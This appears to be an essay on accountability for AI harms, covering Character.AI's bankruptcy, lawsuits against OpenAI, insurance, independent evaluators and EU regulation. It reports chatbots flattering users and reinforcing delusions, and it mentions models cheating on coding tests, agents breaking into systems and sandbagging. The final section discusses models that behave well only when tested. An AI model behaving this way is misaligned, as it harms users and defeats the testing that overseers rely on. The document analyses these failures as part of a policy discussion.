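Two former Google researchers launched Character.AI in 2021. Its users chat with characters, many of them modelled on celebrities or fictional heroes, and investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, and in early 2026 the company settled five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

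The lawsuits and regulators changed the product well before the company failed. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month, a decision Fortune (2025) attributed partly to regulators' inquiries. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Other states tried to negotiate safety terms with the company but did not reach agreement before it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

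In court, Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". According to figures from its chief executive, collected in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026. That is about $9.5 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even without legal bills, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. Koebler (2026) likewise reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

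There is little sign that customers turned against Character.AI. The service had more than 20 million monthly users, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, over 12 times the figure three years earlier. But even at its best, Character.AI earned about 27 cents per user per month, less than the roughly 35 cents it spent on computing alone.

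The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI beyond their legal costs by driving away investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them, an exception Friedman allowed in his theory of selection. Investors have good reason to avoid a small company facing an unknown number of lawsuits over children's deaths. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Character.AI also had to compete with ChatGPT and Gemini. High costs were probably the main cause of its failure, with the lawsuits making it harder to recover.

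### Who owns the chatbot now?

The bankruptcy is moving the product to a new owner rather than ending it. On 2 December the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale excludes accounts of users under 18. At the time of the announcement, it still needed a judge's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

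Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that an investment fund set up the buyer in November and that $24.7 million of the buyer's bid is cash. Together with Disney's payment, that leaves roughly $45 million before bankruptcy costs, which families with unsettled claims would have to share with the company's other creditors. The families probably couldn't pursue the buyer instead, because the sale is "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

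The new owner could still face lawsuits over any new harm, so it has some reason to be careful. But the states warned that the ban on chats for minors is voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They wanted any buyer to check ages properly and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions (Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026)). The company says the buyer will maintain its safety standards.

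### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI can pay far more than Character.AI, so the cases against it are a better test of liability. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

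A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would generally have to prove that the company was careless. The families reply that OpenAI chose a design that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is itself a defect.

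One lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. She had not chosen the product that allegedly led to her death. OpenAI failed to stop that lawsuit (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In another, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

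Eight American states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them talking, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many rivals lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A legal approach similar to the states' won $942 million from Meta.

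The states' approach is promising for subtle flaws, because a state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person. But it depends on what the company claimed, so a developer could reduce its risk by claiming less, without changing its model.

### When courts can't trace the harm

In an ordinary American injury case, the victim must show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that a flaw multiplies the risk of some bad outcome by *R*. The share of victims who would have been fine without the flaw is then

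(*R* − 1)/*R*,

which is more than half only if *R* is greater than 2. For lung cancer deaths among the smokers in the Surgeon General's 1964 report, *R* was 10.8, so smoking caused about 91 per cent of them. If a chatbot's flattery makes users 20 per cent more likely to lose their savings in a bad investment, it causes only a sixth of those users' losses. Each victim who relied on the statistics alone would lose in court, even though the total harm could be enormous.

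Asbestos manufacturers were vulnerable to lawsuits partly because mesothelioma has few other causes. Nobody could sue an oil company over a particular heart attack that leaded petrol might have caused, and most harm from subtly bad AI advice would be similarly hard to trace to its cause.

Liability also fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. If a company with assets *W* does harm *H*, and a court makes it pay with probability *t*, its expected payment is *t* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. The table uses invented figures for a company with $50 million in assets.

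| Harm | Total harm | Chance of having to pay | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear injury to one user | $10 million | 80% | $8 million | 80% |
| Slightly bad advice to many users | $10 million | 1% | $100,000 | 1% |
| A disaster with an obvious cause | $1 billion | 80% | $40 million | 4% |

Courts could in theory correct for the second case by multiplying damages by 1/*t*, or 100, but no judge knows how many victims never noticed. Larger damages don't help in the third case, because the company has already lost everything.

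### What insurers will cover

Insurance can help with the disaster in the last row. If governments required AI developers to insure themselves, as most require of drivers, victims could collect more than the developer owned. The insurer would also want to know how dangerous the model was before setting a price, which is why Hanson suggested compulsory insurance for harm to outsiders.

Insurers sometimes notice a danger early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. That was twelve years before the British report on lung scarring. But the insurers only protected themselves, and manufacturers kept selling asbestos.

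Many insurers have reacted to AI by trying to limit their coverage of it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Berkley's wording would rule out claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

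Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely go above $130 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses.

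The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. Armilla first tests the model and pays if its performance later falls well below the tested level, for example from 95 to 85 per cent correct answers. This protects customers from deterioration, but a flaw present from the start would become part of the baseline. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

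Even a well-designed policy covers only losses that somebody claims for. Insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out, so harm that nobody notices or can prove doesn't raise the premium. Insurance therefore strengthens liability where liability already works, but misses the same harms that liability misses. Excluding AI errors from cover can have a useful side effect, because a company that has to pay for those errors itself has more reason to check the AI's work.

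### What independent evaluators can see

Unlike a lawsuit, independent testing could catch a flaw before it harms anyone. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before release, read its private reasoning or examine its internal activity. Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's latest models had only days, compared with several months for GPT-4.

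More access can come with conditions. METR, the non-profit that measured cheating on coding tests, received confidential information from OpenAI for its 2025 report on GPT-5. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR said its other reports did not require such approval.

Evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. The British government funds AISI. Commercial testers such as Irregular earn money from the developers whose models they test. Irregular says it told the developers about break-ins such as Gemini's, but the public learned of that one from a newspaper.

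An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

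AI developers could pay into a similar fund. But Duflo's inspectors could re-measure a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, and nobody has set a limit for flattery by AI systems. Even honest auditors can miss problems, as the team in the sandbagging game did with full access to the models.

### The European Commission's new powers

Regulators can demand access that private evaluators have to request. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

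A large fine is a weak deterrent if regulators are unlikely to find the flaw. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. But if the Commission has a one in a hundred chance of finding the flaw, the expected fine is €15 million, and the developer might save more than that by not fixing it.

In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over break-ins by their agents. These first targets are easier to find because both companies disclosed the break-ins themselves. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts developers' own tests outside the Commission's power. If they are right, the law would cover a model on sale but not the same model during testing, even though the Hugging Face attack came from a test.

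### Could regulation make things worse?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Regulation can benefit large firms because fixed compliance costs take a bigger share of small rivals' revenue. If a rule costs $5 million a year to comply with, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. Such costs could keep start-ups out and leave buyers with fewer suppliers to switch to, which would weaken the market pressure that Hanson and Barnett rely on.

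Regulation has made a technology market more concentrated before, at least briefly. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of this effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. The AI Act limits the problem by placing its strictest duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

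Officials may also act on poor evidence, as those who cited the Los Angeles hospital figures did. But the experts who cleared leaded petrol in 1926 also had poor evidence, and their mistake did far more damage, so waiting for better evidence is not cautious if the product turns out to be harmful.

A rule that relies on a particular test is also weaker if inspectors are lenient near the pass mark, as in Los Angeles, or if AI models look for the answers. If every developer trained its models to pass the same official test, the models could all have the same undetected flaws, and buyers could not avoid those flaws by switching supplier.

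### What would still get through?

The table considers four subtle flaws that buyers could easily miss.

| Flaw | Courts and insurers | Independent testers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild flattery | Few users could prove that it changed their decision | Can measure it cheaply | Have no agreed limit to enforce |
| Expert work that looks finished but isn't | The client may never learn what is missing | Need experts to check each piece of work | Rely on the testers |
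| Slow effects, such as weaker reasoning in children | The harm appears years later and has many possible causes | Finish testing before there is any effect | Could order long studies, but developers would have replaced the model |
| Good behaviour only during tests | Can act once there is visible damage | May pass the model | Rely on the testers and on reported incidents |

Mild flattery would be the easiest of these to reduce, because tests for it have existed since 2022. A regulator could require developers to publish the results, much as some restaurants must display their hygiene grades. Some buyers would then choose a more candid chatbot, but those who enjoy flattery might ignore the results or use them to find a chatbot that flatters more.

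Incomplete expert work is harder to catch because every test takes a specialist's time. If a specialist needs a week to discover that an AI research project skipped its hardest step, testers can examine only a few projects for each model. They would find a model that oversells most of its work, but could easily miss one that does so 2 per cent of the time.

To detect slow effects, researchers would have to study people rather than models. They would have to follow users for years, ideally with the developers' own records, and compare them with similar people who use AI differently. Such a study could show that a training method or a way of using AI is harmful, even if none of the models studied were still on the market.

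A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every inspection and then cause damage large enough for courts to act on. It could also cause many small harms that nobody connects. Monitoring during ordinary use is more likely than a pre-release test to catch these small harms, but developers do most of that monitoring themselves. An outside inspector with access to the developers' records could check whether they act on what they find.
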